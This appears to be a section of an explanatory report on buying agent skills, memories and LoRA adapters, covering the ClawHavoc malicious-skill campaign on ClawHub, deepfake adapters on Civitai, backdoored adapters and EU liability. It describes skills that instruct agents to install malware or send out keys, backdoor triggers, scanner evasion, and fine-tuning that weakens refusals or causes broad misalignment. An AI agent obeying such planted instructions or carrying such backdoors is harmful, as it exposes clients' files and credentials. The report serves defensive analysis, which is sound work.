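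The specification for a memory should state its format, the model that wrote it and, if the memory is searchable, the exact version of the embedding model. The seller should test the memory on the buyer's model, because how well memories transfer from one model to another is weak evidence of how well they transfer in the reverse direction. Fixed records are a sensible choice for tax rates, deadlines and other facts with a known structure, and notes can hold the rest.

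The specification should also list what source material still exists and who keeps it. The firm should keep its own original records when its privacy obligations allow, encrypted, with limited access and a deletion date, as Goyal and Ray recommend. This is harder with a memory bought from another firm, because the original history may contain client information that the seller must not share. The seller could instead keep the history and agree to write a new version of the memory, without client details, when the buyer changes models. If the seller has deleted the history, nobody can restore what the memory left out.

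## Malicious skills on the ClawHub registry

The accountancy firm can learn from a seller's test results whether a skill helps its model, but not whether the author is honest. This matters most on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, where strangers publish free skills that anyone's agent can install. Attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills there in early 2026. Estimates of how common such skills are range from under 1% to 47%, mostly because researchers and registries count different things.

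### The skill format and the agent's permissions

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the skill format in October 2025. A skill is a folder with written instructions in a file named SKILL.md, and it may also hold scripts and reference documents. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill. When a session starts, the agent reads only the header of SKILL.md, which describes the skill. If a user's request matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions and runs any scripts they call for. A tax skill might therefore do nothing for weeks, until a client asks for a return.

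Many skills contain only text. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) covers 238,180 different skills from the code-sharing site GitHub and three registries, ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. ClawHub had the highest share of skills that included a script, at 44%, compared with 12% to 16% for the other three sources.

A skill has no account or permissions of its own. The agent follows the skill's instructions alongside its owner's, using whatever access the owner has given it. According to Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from a Chinese security company, OpenClaw users typically let their agents run commands, read and change files, and use the keys to other online services. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that nothing separates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts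 the agent is already logged in to.

The firm's tax agent can already open client files and send email, so a skill that instructed it to send those files to a stranger would need no further access. The model might refuse an obviously harmful instruction, but it has little chance to stop a harmful script once the script is running. A paid persona package that includes instructions or scripts carries the same risk.

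On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* that it was giving the standard to that foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then, more than 70 agent platforms supported the format. Anthropic also counted 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones's *Agent Skills*, the foundation's own account, attributes these figures to the Skills.sh registry. Anthropic handed over the name, logo, web domain and GitHub organisation, but no registry. The format lets many agents load the same skill, though a skill that helps one model may not help another.

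### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub stores and distributes the skills itself. According to Antiy CERT, the registry's only restriction on publishers in early February 2026 was that their GitHub accounts had to be at least a week old.

Antiy dates the first malicious skill, a supposed trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket, to January 27. Three more followed over the next two days. On January 31, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

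The security company Koi disclosed the attack the next day. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes how the researcher Oren Yomtov and his own OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry. They found 341 malicious skills, or 11.9%, and Yomtov checked every finding. Koi attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, while the other six used different methods. On February 2, VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, also reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills in *From Automation to Infection* (2026).

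Most of the skills looked like ordinary tools for tracking cryptocurrency, summarising YouTube videos or connecting an agent to Google's office software. Their instructions listed a required extra program that was actually malware. On Macs, it was a version of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data, chat logs and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, it could record what the user typed. Two of the six other skills gave an attacker remote control of the computer while appearing to do their advertised job. Another posed as a weather tool and sent out a file containing the agent's keys to paid AI services.

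Being able to read a skill's text protects users less than they might expect. Anyone who opened one of the 335 skills could have read its request to install something. Antiy suggests that the request worked because people who set up AI tools are used to installing helper programs, and because the attackers surrounded it with 500 to 700 lines of convincing documentation.

Later totals are larger, but they cover different sets of packages. On February 5, Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's whole history, including those the registry had already removed. Two accounts had uploaded 1,067 of them. On February 16, Koi raised its total to 824, after continuing to scan the registry as it grew to more than 10,700 skills. Koi's total is lower than Antiy's, probably because Antiy also counted packages that had disappeared before Koi could scan them. The two totals must overlap heavily,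 so adding them would count many packages twice.

Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious packages covers ClawHub's whole history, and most of those packages were no longer among the 3,498 skills on the registry at the time. Dividing the first number by the second gives 34%, which is therefore not the share of available skills that were malicious.

The clean-up was incomplete at first. Antiy found 60 malicious packages from one account still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report skills, and ClawHub began to hide any skill reported by at least three people. This is quick, but it works only after someone notices a problem, and three hostile users could hide an honest competitor's skill.

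### Why estimates range from under 1% to 47%

The lowest estimates come from studies that confirmed malicious skills. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious, so about one warning in three was false. The paper also cites Liu and colleagues, who had earlier confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. *ClawdPwned*, another audit, judged 49 of 2,556 OpenClaw skills likely malicious.

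The highest estimate is the share of skills that ClawHub's own scanners flagged. In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues compared it with the shares at two other registries.

| What the estimate counts | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed malicious, Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Confirmed malicious, Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | 0.27% |
| Flagged before manual review, Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | 0.41% |
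| Likely malicious, *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 1.9% |
| Malicious at the height of the attack, Koi | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Flagged by SkillsDirectory's scanner | Its own listings | 6.0% |
| Flagged by Skills.sh's scanners | Its own listings | 23.0% |
| Flagged by ClawHub's scanners | Its own listings | 46.8% |

The estimates vary partly because they use different definitions. The security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills and, according to Guo and colleagues, confirmed 76 malicious payloads, which is 1.9% if each was in a different skill. Holzbauer and colleagues report from Snyk's research that 13.4% of the skills had a critical security flaw and 36.82% had flaws such as careless handling of passwords. But 36.82% of 3,984 is 1,467, the number that Snyk's own headline gave for "malicious payloads" and that Wang and colleagues repeat.

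Not every security flaw in a skill is an attack. For example, Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working passwords and access keys in published skills, but these mainly endanger the authors who left them there.

False positives account for much of the rest. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 30 are malicious, and its scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The scanner would flag 27 malicious skills and about 499 harmless ones. About 5.3% of the registry's skills would appear malicious, although the true share was 0.3%, and about 95% of the warnings would be false.

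Skills are especially likely to be wrongly flagged as malicious because useful ones often do things that malware also does. A tax skill has to open confidential files and may need to contact a government website. Whether these actions are suspicious depends on what the skill is for.

Scanners also differ on which skills they flag as dangerous. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills (31%), but 6,032 of these were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

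The researchers then sampled skills that two scanners had both rated risky and used a language model to check whether each fitted the GitHub project around it. For instance, a skill that handles passwords is less surprising in a password manager's project. Of 2,887 skill-project pairs, only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

That 0.52% is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills. The check excluded ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub project for comparison, so it can't show that most of the 46.8% flagged on ClawHub were false alarms, though this seems likely. The model received only extracts from each project, and Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build an innocent-looking project around a malicious skill. Two reviewers inspected 18 projects by hand and judged them all benign, but that sample is too small to show how many attacks the method misses.

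The rate of malicious skills a survey finds also depends on when it is done, because a few accounts produce most of the known malicious skills. Two accounts uploaded 81% of the 703 that Guo and colleagues collected from public sites, and more than half of Liu and colleagues' 157 came from a single upload of skills impersonating well-known brands. The rate can therefore fall sharply within a week if the registry removes one person's uploads. Koi examined ClawHub when the rate was high, as did the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed, according to Unit 42.

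The confirmed rates are minimums, since Wang and colleagues reviewed only the skills their detector had flagged. They are still better estimates of deliberate attacks in large collections than the registries' figures. The evidence suggests that known attacks made up well under 1% of those collections, but a much larger share of ClawHub for a few weeks. Risk also depends on what a buyer installs. Koi found 111 malicious cryptocurrency tools, so someone looking for a wallet tracker faced a much higher risk than average.

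### What scanners catch

To test detection tools, Guo and colleagues needed skills they knew to be malicious. They generated candidates, ran each with an agent in an isolated environment, and kept the 3,214 whose harmful behaviour they observed. They added 703 malicious skills from public sites and 27 test samples from existing tools, along with 4,000 harmless skills for comparison.

Of the 12 tools tested, the best one designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks carried out through code but did far worse on attacks written as instructions to the agent. This gap matters for text modules because a skill can be harmful without containing any code.

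A tool's measured performance could depend heavily on the test sample. VirusTotal's recall, the share of malicious skills it caught, varied by 66 percentage points between samples. It ranked near the bottom on one sample and at the top on another drawn only from public sites. One kind of attack, in which a skill requires a fake helper program, made up 86.3% of that public sample. A tool that recognises this pattern will score well on the sample but may do worse when attackers change methods.

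Tools built for other purposes were not adequate substitutes. Some caught many malicious skills, but one wrongly flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless ones.

Attacks through instructions were nearly absent from the public sample. They may be rare because they are less reliable. When Guo and colleagues generated their own, 75.8% worked in testing, compared with 94.5% of attacks through code. But they are also the hardest to detect, so researchers may have found fewer of them.

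### Later reports

In June 2026, the security firm AIR said that a harmless skill it had made as a test had reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, 2026). The skill had passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. The 26,000 figure is AIR's own, and because the skill was harmless, the test shows how widely a skill can spread but not how many agents would have obeyed a harmful instruction.

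In August, Zenity Labs described a family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. This method is a serious problem for any registry that checks a skill only once. The download figure is not a count of victims, because some users may have downloaded a copy while it was still harmless and one user can download a skill many times.

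The latest large study, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026), draws on 35,878 submitted skills. This is the size of the collection, not the number of malicious skills. Submitted files are not a random sample of what people install, so even knowing reliably what share of them were malicious would not give the rate on ClawHub.

### Remedies and the problems they leave

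ClawHub now scans skills with VirusTotal and its own detector, which uses a language model. Scanning is inexpensive and can quickly remove copies of known attacks. Checking a skill against its GitHub project also cost little, about one cent per skill in experiments by Holzbauer and colleagues. However, users learn to ignore warnings from a scanner that flags nearly half of a registry, and a clean result applies only to the version scanned. The security company ESET warns that a developer could make a useful skill malicious for a day and change it back before anyone noticed.

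Fixed versions address that problem. A registry can keep an unchangeable copy of each release, and the buyer's software can check the downloaded files against a hash, a short code calculated from the release's contents. If someone alters even one character, the hash no longer matches.

This would also help registries that only point to files on GitHub. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that depended on seven abandoned projects whose addresses a stranger could have taken over. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent takeovers and told the registries. ClawHub is less exposed because it distributes its own copies of skills.

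Pinning a skill to one version doesn't protect the buyer if that version was malicious from the start, and the buyer receives no repairs without approving an update. Pinning also doesn't cover anything outside the skill's folder. A skill can direct the agent to a web page or program whose contents change later, while the skill's own hash stays the same. In ClawHavoc, most of the malware was outside the skills.

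Signatures can show who approved a release. The publisher signs the files with a secret key, and anyone can use the publisher's public key to check the signature against the files. This makes it harder to impersonate a known company, but it doesn't make an unknown publisher trustworthy. The account that uploaded 677 malicious packages to ClawHub could have signed every one. An attacker who steals an honest publisher's key can also sign malicious updates.

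Limited permissions offer the best protection because they can reduce the damage even when every earlier check fails. The accountancy firm could run its tax skill in a separate environment that contains one client's files and has no internet access. A malicious script could corrupt that client's return but could not send it to anyone. But useful work often needs the same access as theft. If the agent has to read client records and email the finished return, a malicious instruction could use those permissions to send the records to a thief. Limiting access also can't stop a skill from giving wrong tax advice.

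Combinations of skills are harder to control. Suppose one skill saves a summary of each client's finances in a shared folder, and another backs up that folder to a public website. Each works as described, but together they publish confidential records. Wang and colleagues' detector can track information between the files of one skill, but it analyses each skill separately. A buyer with 20 skills has 190 possible pairs. ClawHub, which Guo and colleagues put at over 64,000 skills, has about two billion pairs. The registry can't test them all, so the buyer has to test the set that its agent will use.

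Some of these problems come from having many registries. The same skill often appears on several of them, so copies may remain after one registry removes it. A neutral shared registry could keep one record of each publisher, release and removal. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO), asks who reviews and maintains skills and how users can tell where they came from. It proposes treating skills like other open-source software. A shared registry would still need someone to pay for reviews and settle disputes, and an attacker who got a skill past it could reach everyone who relied on it.

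The Agentic AI Foundation is a neutral home for the format, but it has not become such a registry. Anthropic has proposed that the foundation's early work include versioned releases, a formal process for changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. Guidance alone would not stop a registry from accepting a malicious upload.

For now, a company can keep its own small library of skills. According to Jones, employees of the marketing company Brainlabs submit skills for human review before their agents receive them, and Block's engineers share hundreds of skills internally. The accountancy firm could do the same with skills from ClawHub by reading each one, storing the approved version and reviewing every update. This is practical for 20 pages of instructions but not for an adapter, because reviewers can't read its weights.

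## Adapters traded on Civitai and Hugging Face

People were trading weight files well before anyone sold personas or skills for agents. Civitai, which opened in 2022, mainly carries LoRA adapters for models that generate images. Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing models and datasets, carries adapters for language models too, so the accountancy firm might find one for its tax agent there but not on Civitai. Civitai is still useful evidence because its files work the same way and researchers have been able to study several years of its listings, commissions and bans.

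### Listings, payments and scale

Each file on Civitai has its own page with a name, a description, searchable tags, example images and a download count. Civitai's currency, Buzz, costs $1 per 1,000. Users spend it on generating images, tipping people who upload models, and posting bounties, which are paid public requests that other users compete to fulfil.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Requesters had paid a winner in 84.1% of them. Most bounties sought tools for steering a model towards content it had not learned to generate, rather than finished pictures. The site rated at least one example image as adult in 43% of bounties, and 323 bounties (6.7%) asked for depictions of real people.

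The accountancy firm could commission a tax adapter in the same way, by describing the result it wants and paying whoever delivers it. But the firm would need a large set of test returns to judge the entries, whereas someone who commissions an image adapter can judge them by looking at a few pictures.

Civitai had about 3 million registered users by November 2024. In *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinić (2026) analysed over 230,000 Civitai models and more than 40 million user-made images.

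Hugging Face has no bounties, and people generally share adapters there for free. Its *hf derivatives monthly* table, from around mid-2026, counts the models that people have built from those of 20 leading organisations. About 225,700 of these are adapters, including 94,320 for Alibaba's Qwen models and 38,865 for Google's. Roughly 51,000 of the adapters are for models from companies known mainly for image generation, so most of the rest are probably for language models.

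The trade is still growing. Constellation Research, citing Hugging Face's summer report, puts the number of models derived from Qwen at 151,448, with 180 to 210 more appearing every day. This total includes fully fine-tuned models and compressed copies as well as adapters.

Few people use most of these files. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) puts the share at 85.6%, based on the summer report. That change is too large for a few months, so it probably reflects a different way of counting. On either figure, a buyer of a specialised adapter can't assume that thousands of earlier users would have noticed a fault.

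### Adapters that imitate real people

Some modules cause harm by doing what their makers intended. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted models that let anyone generate realistic images of a particular person. They first collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, with 14,908,183 downloads in total. Of these models, 80% were also tagged "LoRA".

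Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of these models "sexy". Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Tips for all the models came to about $1,500, or roughly one cent per 100 downloads, so tips can't have been the main reason for making them.

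The researchers then took 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models from both sites, leaving out those with few downloads, and labelled each by hand from its name and description. Flux is a family of image models that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.

| Model family and site | Models labelled | Made to imitate a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) |
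| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 (14.5%) |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

About 96% of the people these models imitated were women, and none of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned the person's consent. Making such a model took only a few photographs and a consumer computer.

Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any images, so the study measures how available the models were, not what people did with them. The first count also relied on uploaders to tag their models correctly. Neither count includes models that people shared privately.

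Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual images of real people but did not clearly ban models that could produce them. Uploaders could therefore comply by choosing modest example images. Moderating modules by their listings generally has this weakness, because sellers choose what a listing shows and the file can do much more.

In May 2025, Civitai restricted some adult content and depictions of real people at the request of its card processor. The processor dropped the site anyway, and 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* that card payments would stop on May 23. Civitai then banned all models designed to imitate real people. It told users that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, and also cited new laws in the United States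 and Europe. Tensor.Art, a competitor, restricted similar models under the same pressure, 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Civitai (2025) announced in October that Civitai Green, its version without adult content, had become a separate site with its own Buzz and card payments. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports a further split in April 2026, when civitai.com became the version without adult content and the rest moved to another address.

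Wagner and Cetinić found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people under the ban, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had organised to save copies first, and they uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" and "Test model". A separate website identified each file.

404 Media found the copies by looking up each deleted file's hash on that website. Hugging Face could in principle use the same hashes to block exact copies, but not altered ones. The company did not respond to the reporter's questions. Hawkins and colleagues read Hugging Face's rules as banning content published without the consent of the people it represents, while 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people.

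About a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face, so the ban probably made most of them harder to find. It could not affect copies that people had already downloaded. If a shop sold modules for agents, its adapters would also keep working on buyers' computers after the shop removed them. The bounty data end before the ban, so they can't show whether demand fell.

### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals

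An adapter can also do harm that its maker never intended. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned chat models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, then gave them harmful requests. After training on one such collection, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with about 16% of the requests, up from under 1%. Training on openly harmful examples did much more damage, but the smaller effect matters more to an honest seller, who would have no reason to look for it.

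In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Qi and colleagues proposed an explanation for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't help with that" usually goes on to refuse, while one that begins to help usually continues. Ordinary fine-tuning data consist almost entirely of helpful answers, so training on them can easily change how an answer starts. When the researchers restricted how much fine-tuning could change the opening words, the models kept more of their refusals and still learned the task.

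The side effects can go beyond refusals. Work on emergent misalignment showed that a single rank-1 adapter, or even training on harmless data, can make a model broadly misaligned. The effect varies with the model, the data and the training settings, so a buyer can't predict the damage from the file size or the training topic.

Suppose a seller trains a tax adapter on 5,000 questions from clients, each with a full and useful answer. None of the clients asked how to hide income, so no example shows the model refusing. The adapter might improve the agent's tax returns but also make it more willing to explain how to conceal a bank account. If the seller tested only the returns, they would report an improvement without knowing about the second change.

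Extra safety training can often repair the damage, as it did for the distilled DeepSeek models. A developer can also mix examples of refusals into the original training data. But someone has to measure the damage first, and adapter listings often give no safety results.

### Backdoors in shared adapters

A backdoored adapter does its advertised job until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase, and then behaves as an attacker intended. *LoRATK* (2024) examined this risk on sites where people download and combine adapters published by strangers. In one experiment, the researchers merged a backdoored programming adapter with a clean mathematics adapter. The planted content appeared in 55% of tests, compared with none when both adapters were clean.

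The merged adapters' two ability scores fell only slightly, from 0.314 to 0.307 and from 0.228 to 0.206. A buyer who checked only whether the combination was useful would probably have accepted it. The researchers made the infected adapters themselves, so the experiment shows that the attack can work but not how many backdoored adapters are in circulation. No survey of public adapters comparable to the studies of ClawHub's skills has determined that number.

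If a skill contains an instruction to send client files to a stranger, the firm can find it in the skill's text or code. It can't find such an instruction by reading an adapter, which consists of numbers. At rank 8, an adapter for 72 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 4.7 million of them. Each number has an effect only in combination with the others and with the base model's weights. The behaviour the attacker added and the ability the buyer wanted can depend on the same numbers.

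Software can still check adapters for statistical traces of a backdoor. *PEFTGuard* (2024) trains a classifier on the weights of adapters known to be clean or backdoored, then uses it to classify new adapters without running the model. The main tests used LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B. Accuracy was 100% on two collections of adapters trained to follow instructions. On adapters that sort news by topic, it ranged from 98.33% to 100% across four kinds of attack.

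These are excellent results, but the classifier learned from examples of known attacks, and Llama-2-7B dates from 2023. A detector for Llama-2-7B adapters may not work on adapters for a recent Qwen model. Even a small error rate would matter on a large site. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean adapters would flag about 940 of the 94,320 that Hugging Face lists for Qwen.

The file format poses a separate risk that is much easier to avoid. Some older weight files can run hidden code on the buyer's computer when it loads them. The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, stores only the numbers and a short description, so loading a file can't start a program that way. The format doesn't prevent a backdoor in the numbers.

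### What a buyer can test

The firm can't read an adapter, but it can compare the base model's answers with and without it. The comparison should include ordinary tax work, improper requests such as a client asking how to invent a deduction, and legitimate requests that sound improper. The last group matters because an adapter that makes the model refuse to discuss even legal tax avoidance would also be a poor purchase.

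A perfect score is stronger evidence of a low failure rate when it covers more tests. An agent that gave in to 1% of improper requests would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent tests, so a perfect score on 300 varied requests is reasonable evidence that the failure rate for requests of that kind is below 1%. Passing only 20 tests is weak evidence, because an agent that failed 10% of the time would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time.

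This reasoning doesn't work for backdoors, because an attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary tests are unlikely to contain. If the trigger were two particular words in order from a vocabulary of 50,000, a tester would have 2.5 billion pairs to try. The firm can test its own letterheads, client names and standard phrases, since an attacker targeting the firm might use them, but testing can't rule out a trigger.

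A better option is to ask the seller for the training data and train the adapter on a base model from its original publisher. This avoids backdoors added directly to the weights, but not those that come from poisoned data. It also costs more, and the seller may refuse to share the data. If so, the firm should at least record the adapter's hash and the exact version of the base model, test the two together under its own system prompt, and repeat the tests after adding or merging another adapter.

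An adapter can't open a file or send an email by itself, but it can influence an agent that does both, so limiting the agent's permissions reduces the possible damage, as it does with skills.

### Who answers for a modified model under EU law

Suppose the supplier built its tax adapter on a Qwen model and sells it to the firm in Germany. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. Alibaba made the base model, but the supplier changed how it behaves, so either might seem responsible for the adapted model.

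In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explained when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, this happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission assumes a change is significant when it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

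Almost no adapter comes close. A common estimate of training computation is

C = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold of one third is 2.4 × 10²³. If the supplier trains its adapter on 10 million tokens of tax questions and goes through them three times, the same formula gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, and LoRA training usually takes somewhat fewer. The supplier could do about 167,000 times as much training before reaching the threshold.

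The Commission intended this result. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will not make a developer a provider, and that a developer who does cross the threshold has duties only for the modification. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the Commission expects few current modifications to cross that threshold.

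A high threshold sensibly spares thousands of hobbyists and small companies from paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of how much an adapter changes a model's behaviour. The rank-1 adapter that made a model broadly misaligned would fall far below the threshold, as would the Civitai adapters that imitate real people. The guidelines leave some room for judgement, because they describe significant changes in terms of effects and use computation as an indicator. Even so, the claim that a tiny adapter had created a new model would contradict the Commission's expectations.

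A model loses the AI Act's exemptions for open-source releases if its provider requires payment for commercial use, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. This affects companies that sell whole models. A supplier whose adapter stays below the threshold doesn't need the exemptions, because it isn't a provider of a general-purpose model.

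The supplier and the firm still have other responsibilities. The AI Act's separate rules for AI systems depend on what a system does, not on how much training it took. Data protection law applies if the adapter learned from client records. The firm remains responsible to its clients for their tax returns, so its contract with the supplier should specify who pays if the adapter causes a loss.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their providers in August 2026. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and can make someone who substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses such as a client's tax penalty.

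In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required online platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not cover the adapters that produce such images. Hawkins and colleagues had pointed out this gap a year earlier and suggested that regulators should be able to act against people who create or use such models.

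### Licences that pass to derived models

The base model's licence usually restricts what people can do with an adapter built on it. Many Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and sell them if they keep the required notices. The AI Wire lists this among the reasons so many people build on Qwen. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a derived model to pass on the licence, display "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama".

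Other licences restrict how people use a derived model. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 licence lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to impose the same list on its users. The licence for FLUX.1 [dev], a popular base for image adapters, allows only non-commercial use of the model and its modified versions unless the user buys a commercial licence. A business therefore can't always lawfully use an adapter that is free to download.

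An adapter does nothing without its base model, so the buyer has to follow the base model's licence even if the adapter is not itself a derived model. A seller might argue that it isn't, because the file contains none of the original weights, but that argument is weak under licences that define derived works broadly. A firm that merges modules from several sources has to satisfy every licence at once, which may be impossible when one forbids commercial use.

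Whoever uploads a file to Hugging Face fills in its licence, so a careless or dishonest uploader can label a restricted model as free for any use. The firm should therefore find the base model's original page, read the licence there, and keep a dated copy with the adapter.
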